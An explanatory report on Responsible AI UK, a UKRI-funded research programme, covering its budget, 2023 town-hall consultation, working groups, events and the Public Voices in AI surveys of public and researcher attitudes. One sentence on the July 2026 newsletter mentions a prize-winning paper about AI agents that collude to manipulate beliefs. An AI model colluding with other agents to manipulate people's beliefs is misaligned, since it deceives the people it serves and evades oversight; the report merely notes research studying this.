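# How Responsible AI UK works with the public and with researchers

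## What is Responsible AI UK, and how did consultation shape it?

Responsible AI UK (RAi UK) is a national research programme on how people can design, use and govern artificial intelligence so that it benefits society and does as little harm as possible. It began on 1 May 2023. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's largest public funder of research, pays for it. The University of Southampton leads it with seven partner universities: Cambridge, Glasgow, King's College London, Nottingham, Queen's University Belfast, Swansea and University College London. Gopal Ramchurn, professor of AI at Southampton, is its chief executive.

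RAi UK carries out research and awards grants to teams elsewhere. *Connecting UK Research to Responsible AI* (Ramchurn, 2024) puts the core team at about 20 researchers, in fields from deep learning to social psychology and technology policy. In UKRI's *Responsible AI UK impact accelerator round one*, the first call for applications, RAi UK's own investigators could join a project as co-investigators or advisers, but could not lead one or charge their time to it.

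Published figures for the budget differ because UKRI added funding later. UKRI's *£54m to develop secure AI that can help solve major challenges* announced £31 million in June 2023, while Responsible AI UK's first annual report, *Vision to Reality* (2024), gives £35 million. In 2024 UKRI committed a further £4 million to support the programme's three largest projects and two smaller "satellite" ones, according to its *£12 million for UK projects to address rapid AI advances*.

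It is less clear what the original £31 million covers. In a summary of UKRI's call for a team to run the programme, the University of Cambridge (2022) listed a total budget of £31.2 million and a single award of up to £25 million "at 80% full economic cost". Full economic cost is the whole cost of the research, including overheads. UKRI normally pays 80% of it and the university pays the rest. Since £25 million is 80% of £31.25 million, the £31 million may be the full cost rather than UKRI's contribution, although UKRI describes it as the sum awarded. The Cambridge summary gives a five-year term ending on 31 March 2028, and King's College London's *Responsible AI UK* also describes a five-year programme, but UKRI wrote of four years in 2024.

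### Who runs it

RAi UK divides its work among teams that it calls Pillars. There were five at the start:

- Research and Innovation, which runs most of the funding calls
- Skills
- Public Engagement, Outreach and Policy (PEOP)
- Equities, which oversees equality, diversity and inclusion, and also responsible research and innovation (the practice of anticipating a project's effects, reflecting on them, engaging those affected and acting on what is learned)
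- Ecosystem Coordination, which connects RAi UK with other AI research bodies

Sana Khareghani, a former head of the UK government's Office for AI, chairs the PEOP pillar, and Kate Devlin, professor in AI and society, is her deputy. Both work at King's College London. They held these posts in the 2023-24 annual report and on the Responsible AI UK leadership page in May 2026, and Responsible AI UK's *Professor Sana Khareghani* still listed her as chair in August. The Research Pillar changed chairs in July 2025, when Bashar Nuseibeh of the Open University replaced Joel Fischer of Nottingham, according to Responsible AI UK's *RAi UK Annual Report 2025* (2025).

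The PEOP pillar covers policy and public engagement, which Khareghani led in late 2023, and a creative and outreach strand, which Devlin ran at the time. Its priorities for 2024-25 included telling policymakers about project findings, coordinating public engagement across the funded projects, informing national surveys on attitudes to AI and hosting creative events. Calling all of this "engagement" can obscure the differences between the activities and their audiences.

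Public engagement is any activity in which researchers and the public exchange information or views. For example, AIPAS, an RAi UK project on police use of AI, consulted citizens across the UK. Outreach is mostly one-way and takes research to people who would not otherwise come across it. For example, the ART-I project planned an exhibition of new art about AI in Nottingham for autumn 2025.

In a public dialogue, members of the public learn about an issue, discuss it and give views meant to inform decisions. The nearest example from RAi UK's first year is the People's Panel on AI, a citizens' jury that reviewed the AI Fringe. RAi UK co-founded the Fringe, a series of events, to complement the government's 2023 AI Safety Summit. Community-building connects people who already work in a field. For example, in April 2024 RAi UK hosted more than 80 people from UKRI's new AI research hubs and doctoral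 training centres.

Responsible AI UK spent much of its first year on community-building, which need not involve the public. Ramchurn wrote in the 2023-24 annual report that the programme had "focused on building a community".

### The 2023 consultation

Within two months of its launch, RAi UK began consulting through town halls, which were open meetings with presentations followed by roundtable discussions. About 100 people attended the first, at Goodenough College in London on 26 June 2023. According to RAi UK's published account, Dame Wendy Hall, a Southampton computer scientist and one of the programme's leaders, said that "AI safety" had suddenly become the buzzword and that the subject needed "some sanity". Ramchurn set out the mission. Matt Jones of Swansea University recalled what the Industrial Revolution had done to Wales and asked how to avoid extractive technologies this time.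 Other team members described their plans for policy, outreach, skills and inclusion.

The audience then split into five parallel roundtables on standards and regulation; the future of work; health and social care; sustainability; and defence, security and the judicial system.

Town halls followed in Belfast on 11 September, Glasgow on 25 September and Cardiff on 11 October. These three meetings included 16 roundtables, according to King's College London's *King's delivers AI advice with Responsible AI UK* (2023). With the five in London, that makes 21. RAi UK gives a total of 22, which may include a separate roundtable on writing and publishing held on 19 September. Ramchurn's slides list further topics from the town halls, including financial services, manufacturing, large language models and AI in social science research.

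On 30 October the programme's leaders discussed the findings from the devolved nations at the AI Fringe. Responsible AI UK's *Responsible AI Research* (2023) billed the session as a contrast with the outputs of the government's summit. On 30 November, RAi UK opened its largest funding call, for the Keystone Projects. Applicants had to address at least one of the three themes set out in UKRI's *Responsible AI UK keystone projects*.

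The theme "Responsible AI-powered organisations and economies" is about what happens when organisations adopt AI. Researchers were to study whole systems of people and machines, not just single algorithms. They were also to ask which principles suit a particular sector, such as healthcare or justice, or a setting where failure would have serious consequences. The theme also covers retraining workers.

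"Addressing harms, maximising benefits of AI" covers trade-offs in privacy, bias, accessibility, labour rights, social justice and sustainability. It also covers validation and auditing, on the grounds that an AI system that works in one setting often does not work in another.

"AI law, governance, and regulation in an international context" starts from the observation that people have few ways to get redress when an automated public service treats them badly. It also covers the diverging approaches of the EU, China and the US, and the question of what British research can add to the global debate.

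### From consultation to funding calls

In the annual report, RAi UK credits the consultation with having "directly influenced our funding calls", and the Keystone call in particular. Across all schemes those calls attracted more than 370 applications. RAi UK funded 23 projects, so at best about one application in 16 succeeded. The projects involved researchers from 28 UK universities and more than 150 partner organisations outside academia. (The portfolio has since grown: RAi UK listed 28 projects in its 2025 report, and Responsible AI UK's *RAI UK Awards £200,000 Collaboration Grants* (2026) announced 11 more small ones.)

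The order of events makes the claim of influence hard to accept for most of the original 23.

| Scheme | Call opened | Town halls held by then | Projects funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact Accelerator | 7 July 2023 | London | 7 |
| International Partnerships | 31 July 2023 | London | 11 |
| Keystone Projects | 30 November 2023 | All four | 3 |
| Satellite Projects | Not in RAi UK's timeline | Unclear | 2 |

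Eighteen projects came from calls that opened when only the London meeting had taken place. The Impact Accelerator call, for work that puts existing research to use, closed on 7 September, four days before the Belfast town hall. Neither that call nor UKRI's *Responsible AI UK international partnerships* mentions the three themes or any consultation. The partnerships call took applications in monthly rounds, so reviewers in the later rounds may have had the town halls in mind, but the published criteria did not include the themes.

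The themes applied to few of the projects but most of the money, because the three Keystone Projects received £10.5 million. That is roughly 60 to 70% of RAi UK's first-year project funding, for which the same annual report gives totals ranging from £14.6 million to over £17 million.

RAi UK also says the town halls and other roundtables helped shape 12 "thematic clusters", such as labour and jobs, data quality and public attitudes. It uses the clusters to sort its projects and find connections between them, which is a more modest influence than deciding what to fund.

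### Was the programme "co-created"?

RAi UK states in its annual report that its identity has "truly been co-created with and represents a wider community". Co-creation normally means that outsiders share in decisions as well as comment on them. On the published evidence, "consulted" is the safer word, and the community was mainly professional.

Responsible AI UK's notices for its town halls in London (*RAi UK Town Hall*, 2023) and Cardiff (*RAi Town Hall*, 2023) were addressed to "stakeholders and academics of all disciplines". Both meetings ran from 11am to 4.30pm on a weekday. They were open, so interested residents could presumably have signed up, and some may have done so. But the notices were not aimed at members of the public, and later descriptions of the meetings do not mention them. Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *How are Responsible AI UK connecting the AI ecosystem*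 (2023) refers to stakeholders from industry, academia and policy. In the annual report, Ramchurn lists academia, industry, NGOs and government. The NGOs may well have spoken for people affected by AI, but that is not the same as consulting those people directly.

The number of academics among those attending is unknown. RAi UK gave an approximate total for London with no breakdown by occupation, and its account of the consultation in the annual report has no head count for any of the four meetings. The white paper that followed the AI Fringe has a chapter presenting the view from academia, which drew on RAi UK's roundtables, interviews and written contributions. A disclaimer describes the contents as a synthesis of discussions "amongst academic partners". Because the chapter had other sources, this does not prove that the roundtable participants were academics, but it suggests that RAi UK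 was content to present what it heard there as an academic perspective. Citizens had a separate chapter, based on the People's Panel.

Jack Stilgoe, a professor of science policy at University College London who leads RAi UK's working group on public dialogue, wrote in the same annual report that members of the public "are currently being shut out of conversations about AI". His group has links to Public Voices in AI, a project funded in 2024 to bring public views into AI research and policy. That work started after the themes were settled.

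UKRI named three inputs to the themes in the Keystone call: consultations that included the town hall roundtables, further roundtables with the AI sector, and feedback from RAi UK's own Strategy Group and "other key members of the UK AI community". It did not explain how much weight each carried or who decided the final wording. There also appears to be no public record of the roundtables showing which points came from whom.

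Parts of the programme's identity also predated the roundtables. In its original call, UKRI had asked for a team to build "a diverse and inclusive community across disciplines and sectors", and RAi UK acknowledged in its account of the London meeting that its key term, "ecosystem", was central to that call. The concern with harms is similarly old. By July 2023, RAi UK was describing its approach in the Impact Accelerator call as one that "acknowledges, understands and mitigates" AI's potential harms. The theme on harms and benefits develops that position and is broad enough to fit almost any proposal about responsible AI.

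The consultation looks more influential when its topics are compared with the themes. The roundtables on regulation, the future of work and sustainability all have counterparts in the themes, and the creative industries, which were also discussed, appear in the theme on law as an example of the trouble generative AI can cause. This overlap is decent evidence that the meetings and the themes are connected. It is weaker evidence that participants changed anything, because the London roundtables had set topics, presumably chosen by the organisers. Manufacturing and financial services came up at the town halls, but neither appears in the themes. Gina Neff, RAi UK's deputy chief executive, wrote about the AI Fringe session for the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy and warned that debates on responsible AI risk ignoring the concerns of regional economies. That concern is also missing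 from the themes.

The closest match between the published record of the town halls and the text of a theme is a comment by the organisers. In its account of the London meeting, RAi UK wrote that there were tangible things to do now, whatever the headlines about existential threats. Five months later, the theme on law and governance noted that the government had highlighted longer-term safety issues while "short to medium term risks remain outstanding".

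## How does it connect researchers, partners and the public?

After the 2023 consultation ended, people could get involved with RAi UK in several ways. Anyone can join its mailing list or book a place at many of its events. The routes that bring money or influence are open only to organisations or people with professional expertise. RAi UK describes most of these routes on its website.

| Route | Who it is for | What they do | What they get |
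|---|---|---|---|
| Mailing list | Anyone | Give an email address | News and event notices |
| Open events | Anyone, though some charge a fee | Register | Talks, discussion and contacts |
| Official partnership | Organisations interested in responsible AI | Sign up | A place in the Partner network |
| Working groups | Experts from research, industry, government and charities | Apply | Administrative support and funds for their own calls for proposals |
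| Peer review college | Academic and industry experts | Review applications for grants | Some influence on what RAi UK funds |
| Funded projects | Research teams | Win a grant | Money |

None of this makes an individual a member. People who want to belong to the network can do little more than subscribe to emails and attend events, unless one of the expert groups accepts them. Responsible AI UK's 2025 report nevertheless describes the programme as "an open and multidisciplinary network".

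RAi UK does not appear to have a formal membership for universities. Its invitation to official partners lists businesses, funders, charities, creative organisations, industry associations, think tanks "and more", so a university could perhaps sign up. But universities have mostly taken part by helping to run the programme or by joining the projects it funds.

### Partners and working groups

The Partner network had its own town hall in London on the morning of 22 March 2024, the day RAi UK launched its new branding. RAi UK says its town halls let people "learn about and help shape" its plans, but it is unclear whether the partners changed any plans at this one.

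The size of the network is also hard to judge. The 150 or more outside organisations that RAi UK counted in its first year were partners in individual projects, so that figure doesn't measure the network's size. In 2025 it reported having "engaged" 416 organisations, made up of 236 companies, 108 universities, 37 non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and 35 government agencies, but "engaged" could mean anything from a joint project to a single meeting. Companies account for 57% of the total and NGOs, the group most likely to speak for people affected by AI, for 9%.

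Companies can also advise the programme's leaders more directly. Responsible AI UK's 2023-24 report describes an Industry Advisory Board that would identify gaps in the field and help shape research and skills work. A second advisory group, the Ambassadors Council, has prominent members from countries including China, India and the US. RAi UK launched the council in its present form in October 2025.

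The working groups look like the most powerful of the routes open to outsiders, since RAi UK promised them money to run their own calls. Members of its leadership team chair them. There were four by 2024:

- Health and Social Care, under Prokar Dasgupta, a surgeon at King's College London
- Defence and Security, and the Judicial System, under Muffy Calder, a computer scientist at Glasgow
- AI, Law and Governance, under Khareghani
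- Public Dialogue, under Stilgoe

Calder's group started from a problem its three fields share of how to present and evaluate uncertain results from AI in sensitive settings. Its members were considering how to raise this with the Home Office, the Ministry of Defence and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Khareghani's group brought together legal researchers and people who support regulators, and aimed to build public participation into AI governance.

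By May 2026 the menu on RAi UK's website listed only the health group. The others may have closed or may just not have had a page. In 2025 RAi UK hosted the American engineer Missy Cummings to help develop new groups on transport and on defence and security.

The health group has the most visible results. In June 2024 it organised a symposium for 130 delegates, where it announced the first AI Champions. RAi UK runs the Champions scheme with Guy's and St Thomas' hospital and several other NHS trusts. Champions are meant to combine frontline healthcare experience with knowledge of AI, and to help ensure that the tools hospitals adopt are effective, fair and meet a real need. Dasgupta hoped to have Champions in every UK hospital.

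The scheme started much smaller. A photograph caption in the 2023-24 report names 12 Champions, most of them doctors or professors. One is Elvira Perez Vallejos, who chairs RAi UK's Equities pillar. The scheme was still active in October 2025, when RAi UK held a full-day event for Champions. The scheme gives the programme a useful way to reach clinicians, but they cannot stand in for patients.

### Bringing researchers together

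RAi UK has put more visible effort into connecting researchers with one another. The report for 2023-24 calls the field "noticeably fragmented", and in April 2024 UKRI's new AI hubs and doctoral training centres met at the Royal Academy of Engineering in London to try to deal with this early. Selin Ahipasaoglu of Southampton, representing a doctoral centre on AI for sustainability, said those present had agreed to share resources and develop examples of good practice. Themis Prodromakis of Edinburgh, representing a hub on AI for electronics, hoped RAi UK's network would help the hubs check whether their systems were explainable and trustworthy.

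These statements of intent are weak evidence of lasting cooperation, because people made them just after spending a pleasant day together. But at least one connection lasted, as Prodromakis later co-chaired a national symposium that RAi UK helped to organise.

Some meetings had a narrower purpose. In June 2024, 77 people came to a showcase on AI and net zero. That month RAi UK also began a "sandpit", an intensive workshop where researchers form teams and develop project ideas, for "integrator" work, which RAi UK's own researchers lead. An international sandpit followed from 23 to 26 September. According to RAi UK's 2025 report, sandpits in India produced collaborative projects. The report also mentions two joint projects with CeRAi, an Indian research centre, and these may be the same projects.

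RAi UK holds a one-day All Hands Meeting for the programme each year, including on 10 September 2024 and 18 November 2025. In its 2025 report, RAi UK promised a meeting about the use of AI in critical national infrastructure. It is unclear how many people came to the All Hands Meetings, because RAi UK's *Our Events* covers three years of activity but has no attendance figures.

### The UK AI Research Symposium

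RAi UK and two UKRI hubs ran the UK AI Research Symposium (UKAIRS) at Northumbria University in Newcastle on 8 and 9 September 2025. RAi UK's annual report gives the attendance as 340, from 59 institutions, while UKAIRS's *UK Research and Innovation Partners Deliver UK AI Research Symposium* (2025) gives it as 350. The organisers described it as the first event to bring together AI researchers from across the disciplines that UKRI funds.

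Postdoctoral researchers made up 32% of attendees, professors of all ranks 19%, students 18% and interns 3%. About 27 people, or 8%, came from industry. The remaining 20% are listed only as "other", which presumably includes the government partners and anyone from a charity.

The audience was likely to be heavily academic because UKAIRS's *Call for contributions* limited papers, posters and demonstrations to people funded directly by UKRI's AI programmes, partly to manage demand. The £20 fee given in UKAIRS's *UK AI Research Symposium* was not much of a barrier, and all of it went towards travel bursaries. Over the two main days, researchers presented more than 50 papers and 100 posters, on subjects including AI in law enforcement and the environmental effects of AI. A separate day for early-career researchers followed.

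One of the symposium's stated goals was to shape the UK's research priorities, and it is too early to say whether it did. The praise in RAi UK's annual report comes from James Dracott, who is responsible for AI at the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. He said the event showed "the value of connecting across disciplines". He may well be right, but the council is part of UKRI, which funds the organisers.

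The second symposium took place in Edinburgh on 24 and 25 November 2026, and RAi UK was less central to it. UKAIRS lists the University of Edinburgh's APRIL AI Hub and Generative AI Lab as hosts. RAi UK was one of several collaborators, along with UKRI, the other hubs and the doctoral centres. Prodromakis and his Edinburgh colleague Ram Ramamoorthy chaired the symposium.

UKAIRS was also easier to contribute to, because its *Call for Submissions* was open to students and researchers at any institution eligible for UKRI's AI funding, which includes every UK university. But it was more expensive to attend. The fees listed in *Registration* were £150 to £200, or £100 to £150 for students and early-career researchers. These are at least five times the 2025 price and would put off most people who were merely curious.

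The conference covered AI in general, with responsible AI as one topic among many. UKAIRS's *Poster Sessions* lists more than 115 posters, on topics ranging from peculiar galaxies to menstrual-tracking apps. Some sessions were about entrepreneurship and two UK research labs. A "community panel" included Octavia Field Reid, who works on public participation at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies the effects of data and AI on society. The organisers do not appear to have published an attendance figure yet.

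The symposium also hosted the final of a public engagement competition for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. Entrants received training and made three-minute videos about their work for a public audience, as AIchemy's *UK AI Hubs National Public Engagement Challenge* explains. Although the videos were made for the public, the five best were due to be shown at the conference dinner, where the audience would be policymakers, funders, industry leaders and researchers, according to Erlangen Hub's *UK AI Hubs Launch National Challenge for Early Career Researchers*.

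### Events for the public

The best-known public-facing event is the AI Fringe, which RAi UK describes as a meeting place for industry, civil society and academia. People in those groups mostly have a professional interest, although the People's Panel was an exception in 2023. RAi UK was a partner in a Fringe event for the Seoul summit in 2024, and it listed another Fringe in February 2025.

Other events look better suited to people with no connection to the field. "You Autocomplete Me", on intimate and emotional encounters with technology, ran from 6pm to 8pm on Friday 6 June 2025. Its subject is close to Devlin's own research. In February 2025, an evening of artist talks and live performances launched a project on AI and music. People who work during the day could get to either event more easily than to the 2023 town halls, though it is unknown who attended.

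The AI+Us Alliance was a more deliberate attempt to reach new audiences. RAi UK's *AI+Us Alliance* describes regional roadshows in schools and community halls, where RAi UK and the skills projects it funds would show hands-on materials for learning about AI. However, the three Alliance days in early 2026 all took place on university premises.

The University of Nottingham held the first event, which was free and family-friendly, on Saturday 31 January. RAi UK's *AI+Us Alliance 2026* advertised games and a chance to ask big questions about how AI works. Students and members of the public attended.

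Glasgow's day, on Wednesday 18 February, had almost the same description but drew a different audience, mostly university students. It ran from 10.30am to 1.30pm, when most schoolchildren and many people with jobs couldn't attend. University of Glasgow's *AI+Us Festival 2026* addressed people who were "around the Main campus" and listed the day under academic and student events.

The Southampton event, on Saturday 7 March, had the most ambitious content. AI@Southampton ran it with RAi UK's support. RAi UK's *AI+Us Alliance 2026* invited people to work in groups on problems facing their local area, such as carbon emissions or access to services for vulnerable people. RAi UK's later account describes an audience of students from across the university and does not mention local residents, who would have been the obvious people to ask about local problems.

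RAi UK has not given attendance figures for the three days. Its descriptions suggest that only the Nottingham day clearly reached the general public. These were pilots, which are convenient to run at a university, so the Alliance may still hold later events in community halls.

### Newsletter, webinars and a podcast

RAi UK was still publishing its newsletter, *Connect*, in July 2026. In that month's issue, RAi UK (2026) congratulated Devlin on joining a government College of Experts and congratulated five researchers on a prize for a paper about AI agents that collude to manipulate beliefs. This news is useful to people who already follow the field, but probably of little interest to anyone else.

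The webinars have a similar audience. RAi UK began a general series in late 2023 and followed it with three others:

- **In Conversation** had ten sessions between July 2024 and June 2025. Most of the guests were academics, including the economist Diane Coyle and the leaders of the Keystone Projects, but one session was with Google DeepMind.
- **Spotlight** covers the programme's own progress. It started in June 2025 with a review of RAi UK's first two years, and four more sessions were due in June 2026, on strategy, research, impact and early-career work.
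- **The Collaboration Grant series**, from April to July 2026, took its topics from the small grants that RAi UK had recently awarded. They included AI in public services and the gender pay gap.

All ten In Conversation sessions started at 11am or noon on a weekday, which suits people who can attend as part of their job. A webinar outside these series, "A Teen's Perspective on AI, Social Media, and Mental Health", started later, at 4.30pm on a Wednesday in July 2025. RAi UK also keeps recordings, videos and interviews with experts on its website, so people can watch some of them in their own time.

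The "Living With AI" podcast belongs to a programme that preceded RAi UK. The UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) Hub set it up, according to TAS Hub's *Living With AI Podcast*. It is sometimes taken for an RAi UK podcast, which is understandable because Ramchurn directed the hub and Devlin was its director of advocacy and engagement. The podcast covered subjects such as driverless cars and robots in space, and reached 52 episodes. The last, a bonus about early-career researchers, came out on 28 August 2024 and was still the latest in a listing from February 2026, so the podcast has probably ended.

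### How many people has it reached?

For 2023-24, RAi UK reported more than 1,350 newsletter subscribers, 3,600 website visitors a month and 6,250 event attendees. Its two social media accounts had more than 3,500 and 2,000 followers. This is a respectable audience for a new research programme, though very small for a national conversation about AI.

The attendance figure for events is the hardest to interpret. The London town hall, the April 2024 meeting and the two specialist events that June together drew about 390 people, or 6% of the total. The rest presumably came from the other town halls, webinars and larger events such as the Fringe, where RAi UK was one of several organisers. The total may also count the same person many times, so a researcher who went to a town hall, a symposium and five webinars could be counted as seven attendees.

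By August 2025, RAi UK's researchers had reported 432 "engagement activities" through Researchfish, an online system where grant holders record what their work has produced. That would average about 15 for each of the 28 projects then in the portfolio. RAi UK published the number in a summary of its "impact", but it only counts what researchers did. A workshop with schoolchildren counts the same as a talk to civil servants, and the number does not show how many people attended or whether they influenced the research.

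All of these numbers come from RAi UK or the people it funds. An independent evaluation would need to find out how many of the people reached had no professional connection with AI, and whether RAi UK changed anything after hearing from them.

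## How has it gathered public views of AI, and who has used them?

RAi UK set up its Public Dialogue working group to plan how the programme would hear from the public. RAi UK lists five members besides Stilgoe, the chair:

- Octavia Reeve, an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute
- Jeni Tennison, founder of Connected by Data, which works to give communities a say over data and AI
- Diane Beddoes, who leads on dialogue at Sciencewise, a programme that helps public bodies consult people about new technology
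- Helen Kennedy, director of the Digital Good Network, a research network based at the University of Sheffield
- Mhairi Aitken, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI

The group's members are all professionals, as in RAi UK's other working groups. The group was to choose which issues a dialogue would cover, commission small studies and set the agenda for a "groundbreaking public participation initiative".

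It is unclear whether that initiative ever took place, and RAi UK's description of it has no date, budget or format. The closest match is Public Voices in AI, a one-year research project that involved the organisations of everyone in the group except Beddoes, but it was much smaller than the phrase suggests.

### Public Voices in AI

The project ran from April 2024 to March 2025. Kennedy led it with Ros Williams, also of Sheffield. Their partners were the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, University College London (UCL) and the consultancy Elgon Social Research. UKRI invested £850,000, according to the University of Sheffield's *Public Voices in AI*. Most descriptions name RAi UK as the funder, but the University of Sheffield also credits BRAID, an arts and humanities programme on responsible AI.

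Susan Oman and Sara Cannizzaro, both of Sheffield, reviewed 320 pieces of existing evidence on how people feel about AI. For each one, they recorded who had done the research, whom those researchers had asked and how. Oman reports in *Improving AI is reliant on evidence that includes people's experiences and opinions* that researchers who were positive about AI tended to find a positive public, and critics tended to find a worried one. This may be because researchers word their questions to suit their views, or because the two groups study different uses of AI. People are more positive about AI that reads cancer scans than about AI that assesses benefit claims.

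Oman also found little research that properly included diverse populations. Some researchers recruited people from minority groups but never analysed their answers separately. Others did what Oman calls "inclusion washing", targeting a group to give the impression that it accepts a technology. In one example, researchers reported that black women supported using AI to diagnose breast cancer, but they had asked only black women and had worded the questions in a way that made this result likely. Oman and Cannizzaro's own views about inclusion may, by their own argument, have affected what they found.

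The Ada Lovelace Institute ran the community research in Belfast, Southampton and the London borough of Lambeth. It worked with local "Community Researchers" to reach people whom researchers rarely ask about AI. According to the Institute's *Public voices in AI*, the conversations started with what a good society would look like and then turned to whether AI would help or hinder it. This avoided the assumption, common in consultations on technology, that people want the technology at all. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025) reported low public confidence in the direction of AI policy and a "forceful case for consensual and public-centred policy-making". Research like this is good for explaining why people hold a view, but conversations in three places cannot show how common that view is.

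### The People's Advisory Panel

Six members of the public advised the project's researchers. Connected by Data, which had run the People's Panel at the 2023 AI Fringe, recruited them in June 2024 from people who had already taken part in public engagement on AI. That experience presumably made them better at challenging researchers, but it made them less typical of the public.

The panel met six times between July 2024 and February 2025. According to Connected by Data's *Public Voices in AI*, its topics included which uses of AI to ask about in a national survey and which communities were missing from the planned qualitative research. Panel members later spoke at events in Parliament and Sheffield, and in a webinar that Davies (2025) describes in *Public Voices in AI webinar series*.

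Tim Davies of Connected by Data, who led the work on the panel, said in a talk to funders that its members had shaped survey designs, "grantmaking calls and decisions" and the presentation of findings (Davies, 2026, *AI Funders Conference*). Some of this is plausible, because the panel discussed the national survey three months before it began, and Oman credits the members with the decision to present the evidence review as a webtoon, a comic that people scroll through online.

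The claim about grantmaking calls is harder to accept. Applications to the project's fund were due by 20 June 2024, and the panel first met in July. Its members could have influenced which projects won money, but probably not the terms of the call. The panel also met too late to shape the project's other survey, of AI researchers, which had opened on 20 June.

### The fund for community projects

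RAi UK's *Satellite projects* lists the Public Voices in AI Fund at up to £195,000. A notice from Action Together, a charity that supports community groups, advertised £170,000 in grants of up to £50,000 each. Lead organisations needed established relationships with people badly affected by AI or left out of AI research. They had only 20 days to apply, which probably favoured groups experienced in writing bids.

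The fund supported four projects, according to Responsible AI UK's 2025 report. Grants went to the Migrants' Rights Network, the Workers' Observatory and the arts organisation The People Speak. The report does not name the fourth project.

The Migrants' Rights Network held workshops and interviews with people seeking asylum in London and the south of England. Most were content for AI to make the asylum system faster or more consistent, as long as a person made the final decision, while a minority opposed any use of it. Participants doubted that a machine could understand body language, dialect or cultural differences. They also reported many errors in names, dates of birth and interview transcripts, which may be unrelated to AI. The finding that most participants would accept some AI is more credible because the network campaigns against what it calls the "Digital Hostile Environment" and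 had little incentive to report it. The network's *AI Under Watch* accompanies a guide to obtaining one's own case records, which was written with the participants and is available in five languages.

In Edinburgh, the Workers' Observatory brought together about 20 food delivery riders, mostly of Indian background, for two days of workshops in late 2024. The riders were particularly concerned about dynamic pricing. Villares explains in *Observations on Gig Worker Organising* that an app offers a delivery at or just below the lowest fee it predicts a rider will accept, then raises the fee until somebody takes it. Riders have less than a minute to decide, and they fear that accepting low fees will lead the algorithm to offer them even less in future.

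The riders then wrote a survey and circulated it among other riders. They found average pay well below the minimum wage, and 90% of respondents said the work caused them physical pain. Riders who were unhappy with their jobs may have been more likely to answer. The riders also formed a collective, which was still meeting in 2025.

The People Speak worked in the London borough of Tower Hamlets with a group of vulnerable teenagers and a group of older adults who used a mental health charity's services. Over six workshops, each group used drawing, clay and acting to describe how they came across AI in a typical day, then turned the results into short shadow-theatre films. Participants wanted to know when they were dealing with AI and who owned it, according to The People Speak's *Knowing AI, Knowing U and AIKONIC*. They also wanted a right to reach the person behind the machine, similar to what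 the asylum seekers asked for.

### What the UK public thinks

The Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing Institutes surveyed 3,513 UK residents between 25 October and 24 November 2024. They invited 5,650 people from a standing panel whose members had originally been chosen at random, and 62% took part. They recruited extra Black people, Asian people, and people with low incomes or few digital skills so that they could compare these groups with the population as a whole.

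The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* covers eight uses of AI separately, because people may welcome one and dislike another. While 93% of respondents had heard of driverless cars and 61% had heard of large language models such as ChatGPT, only 18% knew of AI for assessing eligibility for welfare benefits. This gap is worrying because people can choose whether to use ChatGPT but may have no say in how the government assesses their benefits claim.

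People had become more concerned since the institutes' previous survey in 2022-23. Concern about AI in welfare assessments rose from 44% to 59%. Six uses appeared in both surveys. Perceived benefits outweighed concerns for five of them in the earlier survey but only three in the later one: detecting cancer risk, facial recognition in policing and assessing loan applicants.

Views differed widely between groups. Facial recognition in policing concerned 39% of the public, compared with 57% of Black people and 52% of Asian people. People on lower incomes were also less positive about AI in general, even after the researchers allowed for other demographic differences.

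Respondents strongly supported regulation. Laws and regulations would make 72% more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in the earlier survey, and 65% said the same of procedures for appealing against AI decisions. Two-thirds reported encountering harm from AI, such as false information or fraud, at least a few times. That figure is less reliable than the others, because people often cannot tell whether AI produced a scam or a false story.

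### What AI researchers think

UCL's team surveyed AI researchers between 20 June and 22 July 2024. They identified 165,226 authors of recent papers on AI and emailed a random selection of them.

| Stage | People | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 99,516 | 100% |
| Started the survey | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Completed it | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| Included in the analysis | 4,260 | 4.3% |
| Said what worried them most | 3,718 | 3.7% |

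*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the survey. The results come from 4.3% of those invited. A low response rate does not make a survey wrong, and a similar survey of AI scientists had a rate of 8%. But researchers interested in AI's social effects were probably more likely to answer, and the team acknowledges some self-selection. The sample was also 81% male and mostly from universities, with 23% working in industry or government.

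Researchers were much more positive about AI than the public. Among researchers, 87% thought the benefits outweighed or balanced the risks, compared with 57% of the UK public in a 2023 survey by the Office for National Statistics. Only 9% of researchers thought the risks were greater, compared with 28% of the public. Part of the difference comes from the 15% of the public who gave neither answer. Without them and the 4% of researchers who did the same, the gap is still large, at about 91% to 67%.

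The team compared researchers in 92 countries with the public in one, but found no substantial differences between UK researchers and the rest. The two groups agreed more about harms, and both put disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime in their top three.

The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025) reports that researchers tend to hold a "deficit model" of the public, meaning that they put mistrust of AI down to ignorance. They also want people involved "downstream, not upstream", so that the public may discuss how to use a technology once it exists but has less of a say in what researchers build. This is close to the opposite of the approach in Belfast, Southampton and Lambeth.

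Roshni Modhvadia, who co-wrote the national survey report, disputes the deficit model. Modhvadia told Communications of the ACM, for its article *What Do You Think About AI?*, that people have nuanced views that do not depend on technical knowledge. The national survey partly supports this, because respondents who saw benefits in a use of AI often had specific concerns about it too. For example, 64% worried that doctors using AI to detect cancer would rely on it too much.

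### Do researchers worry about extinction?

UCL found that only about 3% of researchers "prioritise existential risks", such as AI causing human extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to the attention such risks get in the media and in policy. They probably report the answers accurately, but they read too much into the figure.

The question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" It measures what comes first to mind, so it cannot show how many people take a risk seriously. A researcher who thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction could still name misinformation, which is already happening. Similarly, only 0.1% of respondents, about four people, named a lack of public involvement, but that doesn't mean the others don't care about it.

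The small percentage for existential risk is also partly due to how the answers were coded. The team sorted them into 51 categories, and even the largest, malicious use, accounted for only 10.6%. Existential risk, at 3.4%, was not far behind privacy (4.0%) and bias (4.5%), and privacy's low share doesn't mean that AI researchers are unconcerned about it.

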